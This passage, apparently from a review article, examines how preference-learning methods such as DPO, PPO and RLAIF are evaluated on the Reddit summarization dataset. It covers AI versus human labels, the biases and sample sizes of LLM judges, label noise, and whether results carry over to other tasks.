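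The last row of the table casts the most doubt on the test. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of those easy comparisons, yet a policy trained on its labels did as well at equal length as one trained on the large model's. Either training averages out many wrong labels, or the test can't separate good labels from mediocre ones. Lee's team found some evidence against the second explanation when they compared two policies that differed only in the quality of their AI labels. The policy with better labels won significantly more often, but they cautioned that this was only one pair.

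The researchers also read the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences, and some of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. A blind rating of 70 examples showed no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

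A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, also concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. But it warns that an AI judge's biases or overconfidence can distort what the policy learns.

### Who judges the winner

Lee's team paid people to judge the final summaries, but most later work on the Reddit data has used a language model as the judge. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used GPT-5-mini, and *GOPO* (2026) used GPT-5. *GOPO* uses the dataset as an example of a task whose answers no program can check.

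Rafailov and colleagues had tested their judge against people. On the close contest between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other (67% to 70%, against 65%). But the overall result depended on the instructions GPT-4 received. When they asked only which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time, so PPO won. When they also asked for concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The researchers used the second version for their main results because it came closer to people's choices, which favored DPO 58% of the time, and because GPT-4 otherwise favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

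Even then, GPT-4's judgments overstated the improvement from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 chose the supervised baseline's summaries over PPO's 32% of the time, while people chose them 43% of the time.

Two judges can also disagree about which method is better. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) measured how often PPO and a similar method called ReMax beat the supervised model. With Pythia as the summarizer, PPO had the higher win rate under a small public reward model (65.8% to 62.7%), while ReMax was slightly higher under GPT-4 (71.2% to 70.4%). With Llama 2, ReMax was higher under the reward model and PPO was higher under GPT-4. The reward model was also used to find the bad summaries that the paper's own method learned to correct, so its scores for that method aren't independent evidence.

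Some of these differences are too small to mean much. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) has GPT-4o compare summaries of 50 posts five times, for 250 judgments in total. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses 500 posts, which lowers the standard error to about 2 points. For comparison, DPO's original lead over PPO was 4 points.

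*TokenRatio* (2026) corrects for the judges' preference for length by estimating the win rate if both outputs were equally long. This makes results fairer, but the judges' instructions still differ between papers. Huang's judges were asked about accuracy, coverage and coherence, while the Wasserstein paper's judges were asked about relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency.

### Whose idea of a good summary

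A method that fits the labels well has learned OpenAI's idea of a good summary. The prompt for AI labelers in *RLTHF* (2025) still lists the same six qualities as OpenAI's guidelines, in the same order of importance. When an AI labeler follows the same instructions as the human labelers did, its agreement with them is weak evidence that other readers would agree.

No one seems to have published a thorough audit of the labels. Huang's results give some reason to do one, because the smallest reward models' accuracy ranged from 50.8% on one batch of comparisons to 77.1% on another. Careless labeling is only one possible cause of this variation, since the batches contain different kinds of summaries and OpenAI documented them only sparsely.

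Papers on noisy labels tend to treat the original labels in the Reddit data as clean. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reverses 20%, 30% or 40% of them at random to see which methods cope best. If the original labels match the researchers' choices 73% of the time, as OpenAI estimated, reversing 20% lowers agreement to about 64%, and reversing 40% lowers it to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Random reversals are also easier to average out than a bias the labelers share, such as a preference for longer summaries.

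### From short summaries to other tasks

Short summaries make the task convenient but limit what it can test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* caps its summaries at 50 tokens. A method can outperform others at that length without having to keep a long argument consistent, find an error in a program or remember an earlier turn of a conversation. Most of the models are also small, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters.

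Huang's team took some summaries from its 1-billion-parameter models and compared each word with what Pythia would have written next before it was trained to summarize. Most words were Pythia's own first choice, and the changes came mainly at the start and end. The researchers concluded that the ability to summarize arguably comes mostly from pretraining. Methods tested on this data may therefore differ mainly in how their summaries open, how much they include and when they stop.

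*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) instead uses the Reddit posts to test models trained to follow general instructions. Only 0.7% of the training prompts were requests for summaries, mostly of formal articles, so the test measures whether a method's benefits carry over to a new task. Training and testing on the same Reddit data can't measure this.

When researchers run the same methods on several datasets, the ranking often changes. In Lee's experiments, AI labels tied with human labels on summaries, but in conversations designed to test safety, the model trained on AI labels gave a harmless reply 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on labels from either people or a 125-million-parameter model. On the Reddit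 data, human labels worked best. The model trained on them won 55.7% of comparisons with the supervised baseline, compared with 52.8% for the one trained on the small model's labels. On two datasets of assistant conversations, human labels worked worst. GPT-4 was the judge, so the change in ranking could reflect the labels, the task or GPT-4's preferences.
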